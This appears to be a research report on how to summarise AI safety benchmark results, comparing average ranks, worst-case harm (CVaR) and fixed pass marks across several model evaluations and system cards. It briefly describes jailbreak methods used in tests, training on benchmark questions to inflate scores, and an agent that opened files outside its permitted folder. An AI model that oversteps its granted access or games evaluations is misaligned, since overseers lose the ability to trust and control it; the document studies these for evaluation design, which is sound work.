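For help with chemical weapons, it makes more sense to set the maximum failure rate by working backwards from the harm than by using a "barely competent" standard. Suppose evaluators decide that someone who makes 50 independent attempts should have at most a 1 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer. The failure rate then has to be 0.02 per cent or less. A maximum of 0.5 per cent, which looked strict in the invented suite, would give that person a 22 per cent chance. Demonstrating a rate of 0.02 per cent would take about 15,000 prompts without a failure, so a maximum set this way may be too expensive to test with random prompts alone.

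Developers can also train a model to reach a target score. Hasan and colleagues trained tiny language models on the public questions of nine HELM Lite tests and kept the tenth test, OpenBookQA, out of the training data. One model, with 69 million parameters, beat the leaderboard's best score on all nine tests but got 0 on OpenBookQA, which makes its weakest-link score 0. Its average over the ten tests still works out to 83.7, higher than the 76.7 average of a hypothetical model that matched the leaderboard's best score on every test.

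A minimum or a set of pass marks would therefore have caught this cheat, but only because one test was missing from its training data. If all ten had been included, it could have passed everything. A hidden science quiz also doesn't protect against a developer who trains on the safety questions, so those have to be secret too. Gilda and Gilda, citing earlier work, say a fixed set of questions stays useful for six to twelve months before too many have leaked into training data, and they propose that every published result carry an expiry date.

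### Pass first, then rank

Evaluators can use a pass mark to rule out unacceptable models, but they need another way to choose among those that pass. Abhishek and colleagues first set a tolerance τ and keep only the models whose CVaR is at most τ, regardless of average harm. Evaluators then compare the remaining models on other criteria.

In the constrained optimisation contests, an algorithm can make up for failing on one problem by doing well on others. If evaluators instead apply a pass mark before ranking, they exclude any model that fails it, however good its other results are. If every model fails, none wins, which is the right outcome and one that no ranking can produce.

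Average ranks depend on which models are compared, so evaluators have to remove the models that fail the safety mark before calculating the ranks. In the example from Perlitz and colleagues, adding two weaker models moved X above Y. If both of those models fail the safety mark, Y should come first, but ranking all four and then deleting the failures would still put X on top.

The rule also separates models whose failure rates are almost the same. With a maximum of 0.5 per cent, a model that fails on 0.51 per cent of requests is excluded, while one that fails on 0.49 per cent is treated the same as one that almost never fails. No test of ordinary size can distinguish 0.49 from 0.51 per cent. Abhishek and colleagues found that the uncertainty intervals for CVaR overlapped for some neighbouring models, so they recommend sorting models into tiers of risk. Evaluators can then exclude the riskier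 tiers and treat models within a tier as interchangeable unless they have another reason to prefer one.

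## Does rank averaging hide safety failures in tests of language models?

The invented suite shows that a model can rank first while failing a safety test. It is harder to say whether this happens with real language models, because hardly anyone has checked. Only Abhishek and colleagues appear to have published both average ranks and a measure of worst-case harm for the same models, and the two measures put those models in almost the same order. Several other safety comparisons report every model's score on every task, which is enough to calculate the ranks, and their results are more mixed.

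### Average ranks beside worst-case harm

In SHARP, three AI judges scored the answers of 11 models to 901 socially sensitive prompts. They gave each answer four harm scores between 0 and 1, for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. Abhishek and colleagues combine the four scores, h₁ to h₄, into one:

L = −ln[(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)].

L is 0 for a harmless answer, 1.43 for an answer with 0.3 on all four scores, and at least 4.6 for one with 0.99 on a single score. The researchers ranked the models on each prompt for a Friedman test. They also calculated each model's CVaR, the mean of L over its worst 5 per cent of prompts.

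| Model | Average rank | Average harm | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.13 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.99 | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.14 | 0.56 | 3.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.15 | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3 235B | 5.26 | 0.59 | 3.90 |
| GPT-4o | 5.80 | 0.75 | 4.52 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.39 | 1.21 | 5.29 |
| Mistral Large | 6.43 | 1.32 | 5.99 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.62 | 1.30 | 5.73 |
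| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.81 | 1.97 | 7.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.27 | 2.15 | 8.40 |

Ordering the models by CVaR instead of average rank swaps only two pairs of adjacent models: Gemini 2.5 Pro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Mistral Large with DeepSeek Chat. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.98. Both swaps may be due to chance, because when the researchers resampled the prompts 10,000 times, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in CVaR included zero for each pair.

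The average ranks hide how much worse some models are. Llama 3.1 405B has twice the average rank of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but five times the CVaR and almost 14 times the average harm. Similar gaps in rank can also correspond to very different gaps in harm. Gemini 1.5 Pro is 0.85 places behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has twice its CVaR, while GPT-4o is 0.81 places behind Gemini 1.5 Pro and has a CVaR 29 per cent higher. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have passed a test that set a maximum CVaR of 3, and an evaluator could not have worked that out from the ranks.

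Abhishek and colleagues designed SHARP to show that averages miss the worst cases, but their results only weakly support this. They report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their worst cases, but in the table above, no two models whose average harm is within 10 per cent of each other differ by more than 14 per cent in CVaR. gpt-oss-120b ranks seventh and DeepSeek Chat eighth on both measures, although the paper presents them as a "decision flip", a pair that averages and CVaR would order differently. The interval for their difference in CVaR runs from −0.23 to 1.25.

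The scores deserve some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were judges as well as models being tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first. Leaving out any one judge reversed the order of at most three of the 55 pairs of models when ranked by CVaR. This is reassuring, but the judges could share a bias, and no human graders checked their scores. A model could also have received a low harm score by refusing to answer.

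SHARP also differs from the usual case because it ranks models on prompts, not benchmarks. A model that fell from first place to last on 45 of the 901 prompts would lose only half a place in its average rank, so this method could easily have missed a model that did very well on most prompts but very badly on a few. Apparently none of the 11 models had that pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score on all four kinds of harm and the two Llama models had the highest, so the method of combining the results made little difference.

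### A weak defence against jailbreaks, and a better rank

The models' strengths vary more in a study by Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*. They scored more than 120 models on nine aspects of safety, security and privacy, such as resisting jailbreaks, protecting personal data, writing secure code and answering harmless requests. Their leaderboard uses average scores. Ranking the 11 models that they list as API-based on each aspect, and averaging the ranks, puts these six at the top:

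| Model | Average rank | Average score | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.56 | 81.8 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.78 | 80.6 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.89 | 78.0 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.17 | 76.9 | 51.8 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 5.89 | 76.0 | 73.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.06 | 80.0 | 98.5 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is third by average score but only sixth by average rank, behind two models that did about half as well against jailbreaks. Its 47-point lead over GPT-4o on that test is worth seven places. GPT-4o more than makes up those places by doing better on six of the other eight aspects, four of them by less than five points. Claude comes last on one robustness test with a score of 61.6, though three rivals are within 1.2 points of it. GPT-4o also has a better average rank than Claude when the ranking covers the 20 models with the highest average scores, so the result doesn't depend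 on this set of 11.

This is the clearest real example of the problem in these data, but it is milder than the invented one. GPT-4o does not rank first, and it has real advantages over Claude, including on privacy (91.1 against 78.7) and answering harmless requests (94.4 against 82.3). Someone running a public chatbot that strangers will attack should probably still prefer Claude. The Friedman statistic for the 11 models is 19.6, just above the 18.3 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level, but the average ranks span only 4.8 places, less than the critical difference of about 5.0, so no two models differ significantly.

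GPT-5 mini beats GPT-4o on both average rank and average score but is 21.7 points worse on privacy. Deniz and colleagues treat it as GPT-4o's successor and call the change a regression, although comparing a small model with GPT-4o may not be fair. An organisation that upgraded based on either average would have missed the drop in privacy.

The choice of weights mattered far more than the choice between scores and ranks. With equal weights, GPT-4o had the seventh-best average score of the 15 leading models. It came first with weights meant for research, which emphasise privacy, fairness and factual accuracy, and fourteenth with weights meant for a coding assistant, which emphasise secure code and resistance to attack. Across 10,000 random sets of weights, eight different models came first at least once.

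Even the separate scores are averages that can hide failures. The jailbreak score combines three types of attack, including requests written in code and requests that another AI model keeps rewriting until one works. Within these tests, the typical gap between a model's best and worst category was 47 points.

### When the average score favours the failing model

*DeepSight* (2026) compares 14 models on nine tests of more advanced risks. In these results, the average score hides an isolated failure more than the average rank does. Kimi K2 Thinking has the highest average score, 74.9, although it behaved safely in only 1.1 per cent of cases on a test of manipulation, the joint lowest result of any model. By average rank, Kimi is third with 6.06, behind GPT-4o with 4.28 and GPT-5.2 with 5.44.

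Kimi's average score holds up despite its failure on manipulation because it has similarly large leads on other tests. It trails GPT-4o by 32 points on manipulation, but leads by 26 on a test of dangerous knowledge and by 21 on each of two tests of honesty and deception. Ranking shrinks these leads along with the deficit, so it matters more that GPT-4o did better on five of the nine tests.

The ranks do not reliably detect the failure, though. If Kimi had come first on manipulation instead of joint last, it would have moved up only from third place to second. The Friedman statistic is 17.5, below the 22.4 needed for significance, so these nine tests provide no reliable evidence that the models differ in general, even though their safety rates on manipulation range from 1 to 33 per cent.

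### Failures that all the models share

GPT-4o ranks first on manipulation in *DeepSight* with a safety rate of 33 per cent, so no other model tested did better. Shared failures like this appear repeatedly in the published results, much more often than cases where the top-ranked model fails and the others do not.

In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote a policy for each of ten areas and tested whether models would break it. The test used 226 prompts, after he removed those that the AI grader had scored inconsistently. The average safety score was 73.2 per cent, but scores ranged widely by area, from 95.7 per cent on misinformation to 24.3 per cent on privacy and impersonation. The six best models averaged between 83 and 86 per cent overall, yet each responded safely to less than half of the privacy and impersonation prompts. Claude Haiku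 3.5 scored highest of all 20 models in that area, with 45.5 per cent, so it would rank first there despite responding unsafely to more than half of the prompts.

How serious those failures are depends on the policy. One prompt was a request for song lyrics presented as being from Adele's next album. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rule by inventing a leak from a private listening session, while Amazon's Nova Premier wrote lyrics and added that they were not hers. Contreras accepts that developers may see such requests as creative or satirical. This policy area had only 22 usable prompts, so the gap between Claude's 45.5 per cent and the 31.8 per cent of several rivals amounts to three answers. His results are good evidence that models share a weakness under this policy, but weaker evidence of severe harm.

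One of Contreras's findings supports comparing models within each task, as the Friedman test does. After correcting for multiple comparisons, he found no significant difference between any two models, which he attributes to having only ten scores per model. The result is at least as much due to his use of a one-way analysis of variance, which ignores that all the models were tested on the same ten areas. According to his statistics, differences between areas account for about 64 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between models for about 15 per cent. Removing the differences between areas first would raise the test statistic for models from 1.68 to about 6.4, which is highly significant. Ranking the models within each area also removes those differences.

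*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) has a still more consistent leader. It tests 14 models on 43 categories of risk, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 overall, but only because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the models. Among the other 12, Claude Haiku 4.5 has an average rank of about 1.4, and a rival outscored it in only two categories. Yet it mostly complied with requests about automated decision-making, scoring 0.21. That was still the joint best result of the 12, nine of which scored 0.05 or less. Neither its average rank nor its average score of 0.89 reveals this weak result. The scoring treats every refusal as correct, so some of the low scores may reflect requests that a model could reasonably help with.

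Ranks hide failures that all the models share. *CAREBench* (2026) tested seven recent models on child safety, running each prompt three times. Failure rates ranged from 2.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0 per cent for GPT-5.4, so a ranking by failure rate would easily separate the best model from the worst. But on three prompts, every model gave an unacceptable answer in at least two of the three runs. If each prompt were scored as pass or fail, all seven models would tie at rank 4 on those prompts, just as they would if all had passed.

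### Winning on average, losing on many tasks

Replacing average ranks with average scores would not solve the problem, as Kimi's result suggests. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) examines how often the model with the better average is also better on most tasks. It compares all 190 pairs of the top 20 models, using HELM's results on MMLU's 57 subjects. In 34 per cent of the pairs, the model with the higher average did better on no more than 60 per cent of the subjects. The top two models were separated by only 0.08 per cent.

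Oh also checked whether the gap between two models was large compared with its variation across tasks, and whether removing up to a fifth of the tasks could reverse the result. He calls a comparison fragile if it fails any of the three checks. On MMLU, 39 per cent of comparisons were fragile, and across ten leaderboards the figure ranged from 39 to 75 per cent. Using more tasks did not lower the rate, which was about the same on MMLU with seven subjects as with all 57. The rate was highest among the top ten models, where people are most likely to claim that their model is the best.

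The highest rate, 75 per cent, came from a forecasting leaderboard scored by squared error, which gives large mistakes much more weight. Scoring the same models on the same data by absolute error gave a rate of 62 per cent. Oh explains that squaring lets one unusual data set dominate the average. Demšar objected to averaging scores for the same reason, and this result confirms the objection on current benchmarks.

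However, none of the ten leaderboards is about safety, and the three checks can mislead when applied to safety. In the invented suite, B has a better average score than A because A answers 80 per cent of harmful requests. B wins on only one test out of ten, and removing that test would reverse the order, so B's lead fails two of the checks and is fragile in Oh's sense, even though it is right. His checks are useful for judging a claim that one model is better in general. But a severe failure on one task will nearly always look like an outlier, and evaluators should not discount it for that reason.

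In *SSP-Bench* (2026), on the other hand, counting category wins favours the model without an especially bad category. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 3.05 per cent of prompts and GPT-20B, a smaller open model, to 2.94 per cent, so their averages are nearly the same. But GPT-5's rate reached 15.28 per cent in one of the nine categories, while GPT-20B's never exceeded 6.91 per cent. GPT-20B was safer in six categories, so it wins a comparison by ranks. This result is partly luck, because GPT-5 could have done just as badly in its worst category and still won the other eight.

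### When should ranks and harm agree?

The results differ mainly in how much the tests agree about which models are safe, which Kendall's W measures. Ranking SHARP's 11 models by their average score on each of the four kinds of harm gives a W of 0.98, or almost perfect agreement. W is 0.22 across the nine aspects in the study by Deniz and colleagues, for the 11 models compared above, and 0.15 across the nine tests in *DeepSight*. When W is close to 1, a model that ranks low on one test ranks low on the others, so any reasonable summary will put it near the bottom. A model's position depends more on how the summary weights different failures when W is low.

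The agreement in SHARP may be partly artificial, because the same judges gave each answer all four scores and may have formed one overall impression of it. Abhishek and colleagues report that the average correlation between the four scores was between 0.64 and 0.89 over all prompts, depending on the model, but only between 0.01 and 0.48 over each model's worst 5 per cent. Some of that drop is expected, because selecting prompts with a high combined score tends to weaken the correlation between its parts. Even so, the worst failures could be more isolated than the averages suggest.

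Deniz and colleagues found that models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to answer fewer harmless requests (a correlation of −0.39), probably because models that refuse more readily do so in both cases. In a suite that includes both tests, refusing readily will therefore tend to raise a model's rank on one and lower it on the other. Privacy was only weakly related to most of the other aspects, so a model's results on those are a poor guide to whether it will leak personal data.

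All these comparisons consist mostly or entirely of safety-related tests. None combines many ordinary capability tests with one or two safety tests, the mix in which average ranks most easily hide a severe failure. In the three sets of recalculated ranks, from Deniz and colleagues, *DeepSight* and *AIR-BENCH Live*, the model with the best average rank did not come last on any test. Three suites are too few to show that the best-ranked model rarely comes last on a test, and they provide little evidence about mixed suites.

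A model that fails badly on one task may also do slightly worse than other models on other tasks, and its poor average rank is then still a warning. *AcademiClaw* (2026) scored six models on five aspects of safety while they worked as agents. On four of the aspects, the models were within about ten points of each other. The fifth was whether they stayed inside the folder they had been given. The two Claude models scored 83 to 85 on this, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 31.6 and had 217 serious violations, mostly for opening files outside the folder. Gemini was also at or near the bottom on three of the other four aspects, so its average rank would be poor.

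## Should AI evaluation reports use rank-based comparisons?

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes its safety test results in a document called a system card. Anyone can calculate average ranks from these results, but the system cards and public scorecards described below do not use them. Their methods avoid some of the problems with ranks but have a few others.

### How companies report safety results

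Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model, but Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards. It gives a separate result for each safety test, usually with a margin of error, next to the results of Anthropic's own recent models. Most tables show the best score in bold and the second best underlined, and under several of them Anthropic warns that this ignores the margin of error. This is a simple form of ranking, but Anthropic does not combine the ranks across tests.

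For dangerous capabilities, Anthropic uses fixed thresholds instead. For example, it considers any score above 0.80 notable on two long tasks about obtaining a virus, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Such scores are part of the evidence Anthropic uses to judge whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule this out for Mythos 5.1, so it applied the safeguards its policy requires for models with that capability.

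OpenAI also compares its models with their predecessors. In its overview of GPT-6 Astra's safety, OpenAI describes the change from GPT-5.6 Sol as a Pareto improvement, which is a gain on at least one measure with no loss on the others. The measures are responding safely to unsafe requests and not refusing harmless ones. This kind of claim doesn't require ranks or weights, but a company can make it only when none of the measures has got worse.

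Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave the results of automated content-safety tests as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers could see whether the new model was safer on each measure but not how safe it was.

All three companies also have safety frameworks that define capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, similarly agree to define measurable tiers of risk and to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the code lets them choose the figures. Neither the capability levels nor the risk tiers depend on a model's rank.

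Two public scorecards combine results. HELM Safety averages the scores on five tests. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives each system one of five grades based on how often it responds badly to prompts from 12 hazard categories. In the first version, from December 2024, the top grade required a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. The other grades depended on how a system's failure rate compared with that of a reference built from small open models. A system with less than half the reference's rate was "very good", and one with more than three times that rate was "poor".

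AILuminate's grades therefore do not change when another company enters a model, whereas ranks can. But all the grades except the top one are relative, a weakness they share with ranks. If the reference failed on 10 per cent of prompts, a system that failed on 4.9 per cent would be graded "very good".

### Ten safety tests, four models

Anthropic's results show what average ranks would add to a system card. The table gives the percentage of cases that each of four Claude models handled safely in ten tests, run without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. In the conversation tests, a simulated user tries to steer the model towards harm over several turns.

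| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, 16 policy areas | 94.67 | 96.34 | 96.67 | 97.09 |
| Child safety, single requests | 99.90 | 100 | 99.95 | 100 |
| Child safety, conversations | 84 | 86 | 88 | 89 |
| Self-harm, single requests | 99.30 | 99.28 | 98.80 | 99.67 |
| Self-harm, conversations | 60 | 69 | 63 | **54** |
| Disordered eating, single requests | 95.69 | 96.89 | 97.07 | 97.88 |
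| Elections, single requests | 99.67 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Elections, conversations | 90 | 91 | 91 | 93 |
| Malicious coding tasks | 90.3 | 83.6 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| Malicious computer use | 85.71 | 93.75 | 84.68 | 85.71 |
| **Average rank** | 3.45 | 2.40 | 2.50 | **1.65** |
| **Average score** | 89.9 | 91.6 | 91.0 | 90.7 |

Mythos 5 has by far the best average rank but came last on conversations about self-harm, where it responded appropriately only 54 per cent of the time. It ranks third by average score, mainly because of that test. By contrast, in the suites of Deniz and colleagues, *DeepSight* and *AIR-BENCH Live*, the model with the best average rank never came last on a test.

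Mythos 5's score of 54 per cent has a margin of error of 14 points. Opus 5 leads it by 15 points, slightly less than the two models' combined margin of about 17, so Mythos 5 may have come last by chance. But even the top of Mythos 5's range is only 68 per cent, so chance alone does not explain its low score.

### What ranks would add

Anthropic tells readers not to compare scores on the conversation tests across risk areas, because each area has its own grading rules. Demšar objects to averaging scores for the same reason. The different rules make an average of 91.6 hard to interpret, a problem that ranks avoid.

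But ranks treat every one-place gap as equal, which is no easier to defend. On single requests about child safety, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.1 points lower than Opus 5 and ranked 2.5 places lower. In conversations about self-harm, it scored nine points lower and ranked two places lower.

Evaluators can also use ranks to test claims that one model is safer than another. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with Mythos 5's. In the table, Mythos 5.1 did worse on eight tests, better on one and the same on one. Only two of the eight losses are clearly larger than the margins of error, so someone who checked the tests one at a time might dismiss the other six.

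Taken together, the losses look less like chance. The Friedman statistic is 9.81, above the 5 per cent significance threshold of 7.81. The average ranks of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 differ by 1.80, more than the critical difference of 1.48. A sign test on these two models, leaving out the tie, gives a p-value of 0.039. Rank methods can therefore detect a small but consistent decline that a test-by-test reading would miss.

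However, this evidence is fragile. The first test covers 16 policy areas, which probably overlap with some of the other tests, and without it the sign test gives a p-value of 0.070. The table also leaves out tests of whether models refuse harmless requests, on which Mythos 5.1 did slightly better than Mythos 5. The decline is also less consistent when the models run in Anthropic's claude.ai app with its standing instructions, where Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on five of eight tests, better on two and the same on one.

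Gordienko and colleagues found that average ranks are harder than average scores to manipulate by training on the tests, which is another argument for using them. This matters most on a public leaderboard with many tests and competitors. In a system card, the developer chooses the tests, competitors and settings, so it has easier ways to improve a model's position than training on the answers.

### What ranks would leave out

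Before releasing a model, a company has to decide whether it is safe enough, and with which safeguards. The model's rank does not show this. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent, so Astra ranks first of the two, with a large improvement. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would get past Astra at least once about 83 per cent of the time. OpenAI has other safeguards that may stop such a person, and the release decision depends far more on whether those are sufficient than on Astra's lead over Sol.

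A defender of ranks could reply that not everyone who compares models is deciding whether to release one. A hospital that wants a chatbot chooses from the models on sale, and a regulator may want to know whether a new model adds to the risk from existing ones. Both need comparisons. But the hospital can also buy nothing, and ranks can't show whether it should, because a model can rank first even if every model is unsafe.

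All four Claude models did badly in conversations about self-harm, and Opus 5 ranks first with only 69 per cent. Publishing the scores next to the ranks would show this, though the ranks would then add little on that test.

Reports also need to describe the settings in which models were scored. With claude.ai's system prompt, the models available in the app responded appropriately in 90 to 100 per cent of the self-harm conversations. Anthropic encourages other companies that build on its models to add similar protections, but some may not.

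The average ranks also depend on which models are in the table. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each beat the other on four tests and tie on two, but Opus 5 has the better average rank, 2.40 against 2.50, because of where the two Mythos models rank on each test. Removing Mythos 5 makes the average ranks of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 equal. All four models are Anthropic's, so first place in this table doesn't show how a model compares with those of OpenAI or Google.

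A fixed set of reference models, published in advance, would stop companies from choosing convenient competitors. But evaluators would have to rerun every reference model whenever the tests changed, and some of the models might no longer be available. Anthropic, for example, notes that results for its older models differ from those in earlier system cards because it regularly updates the tests.

### Could reports do without a summary?

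If a company publishes every result, it may not need a summary. Readers can apply their own priorities, and nobody has to decide how many points on elections make up for one on self-harm. Anthropic does roughly this, and its card is detailed enough to show the self-harm problem that average ranks hide.

But few people will read 200 pages, so Anthropic begins with an executive summary that uses words like "mixed" and "comparable". These words also combine results from many tests, but readers can't tell from them how much weight each test gets. With an average rank, readers can at least check the formula.

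Buyers also make their own summaries. Gordienko and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that a model's leaderboard rank correlates with its commercial adoption. That may be partly because better models both rank higher and sell more, but companies clearly have a reason to care about their position. A buyer who wants to compare models has to collect results from many documents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site alone lists separate cards or addenda for several versions of GPT-6. Companies use different prompts and grading rules, so a ranking compiled from their system cards may be worse than one evaluators calculate from a single set of tests.

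Publishing every result is therefore necessary, but people will still rank models. Evaluators can make it harder to produce a ranking that hides an unacceptable result.

### A possible reporting order

An evaluation report could combine these methods in five steps:

1. Before testing, publish the list of models and the reason for including each one. Set a pass mark for every task on which failure would be unacceptable.
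2. Report each model's result on every safety task, with an interval and a description of the settings.
3. State which models meet all the pass marks.
4. Give each model's worst safety result, as a multiple of the maximum failure rate allowed on that task.
5. Rank only the models that pass, with separate rankings for safety and capability.

The hardest case in the four-model example is the small failure, where average ranks and average scores both put A first. Suppose the evaluators send each model 5,000 harmful requests. Before testing, they decide that a model passes only if the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is below 0.5 per cent. The report would then contain this table:

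| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, out of 5,000 | 100 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Failure rate (%) | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 95% upper limit (%) | 2.4 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Pass mark met? | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst safety result, as a multiple of the maximum | **4.0** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Safety rank among models that pass | None | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Score on each capability test (%) | 81 | 80 | 79 | 78 |
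| Capability rank among models that pass | None | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The table still includes A's capability scores, but A has no rank. B, C and D share the safety ranks from 1 to 3 because the test cannot separate them reliably. The largest difference, between B's five failures and D's 15, has a p-value of 0.041, which is not significant after Holm's correction for three comparisons.

The capability ranks are clearer. B beats C and C beats D on all nine capability tests. If the nine tests are independent, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.004 for each comparison, which remains significant after the correction.

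If all four models answer most harmful requests, the report would not rank them. Its table would show that B failed, even if someone wanted to call B the safest model.

### What it would cost and who might object

The main drawback of pass marks is the amount of testing they require. Anthropic's general test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. Showing that a model's failure rate is below 0.5 per cent in just one combination takes about 600 requests without a failure. Doing so in all 112 would take about 67,000 requests. Evaluators could set pass marks only for the most dangerous areas, but a weakness in one language might then go unnoticed.

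Conversations are harder to test in large numbers. Anthropic's new suite on influence operations, such as networks of fake accounts, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Even no failures in 160 independent conversations would show only that the failure rate is below about 1.9 per cent, and conversations from the same scenario are not independent. Evaluators would have to run many more conversations, accept a higher failure rate or admit that they cannot show the model is safe enough.

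Grading standards also affect which models pass. Mythos 5.1 scored almost two points below Opus 5 on harmful requests, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. In one case it refused to give an injection dose but explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly and counted many as failures even though they discouraged drug use. Mythos 5.1 would have narrowly missed a 95 per cent pass mark, partly because of answers that some doctors would approve of.

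Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, raises the broader objection that a pass/fail label can hide whether a model failed because it misunderstood the instructions, lacked the ability or was too cautious. He also argues that consistent test results alone do not justify a particular threshold. Evaluators could address these problems by recording the type of each failure and explaining how they derived the threshold from the harm they want to prevent.

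His small pilot study is also a warning about AI graders. An AI judge assessed 54 answers and agreed with Reynolds's labels 66.7 to 98.1 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of label, but it agreed with him on none of the answers he had labelled as risky. The study had few such answers and no independent labels to check his against, so it cannot show how common the problem is. It does show that a judge can agree with a person most of the time and still miss the failures that a pass mark depends on. People would therefore need to check a sample of the answers the AI grader called safe, which adds to the cost.

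A fixed pass mark offers little protection if a company can set it aside after seeing the score, even for good reasons. Developers may object that fixed pass marks leave no room for judgement. For example, on a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic gave sensible reasons for calling the result inconclusive: the test seems too easy to distinguish the most capable models, and it uses simulated people as targets.

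Critics of the companies have the opposite complaint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the system card for the next version, released in November 2026. He agrees with Anthropic that the model did not reach the next biological threshold, which concerns replacing rare experts in developing new weapons, but he wants to know what kind of result would have reached it. A report could satisfy both sides by letting developers dispute a failed mark if they publish the failure next to their reasons.

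The reporting order also does not stop a company from choosing an easy pass mark, such as one that A would meet. An independent body could set the marks for the most serious hazards, but companies might object that it would respond too slowly to new models and new kinds of attack.

Some buyers may not want A excluded. A company that uses a model only to sort invoices, and gives outsiders no access to it, may care little about how it responds to requests for weapons. The company can still choose A from the published capability scores, which appear in the same table as the failed safety test, but it would have to add A back to the ranking on its own.
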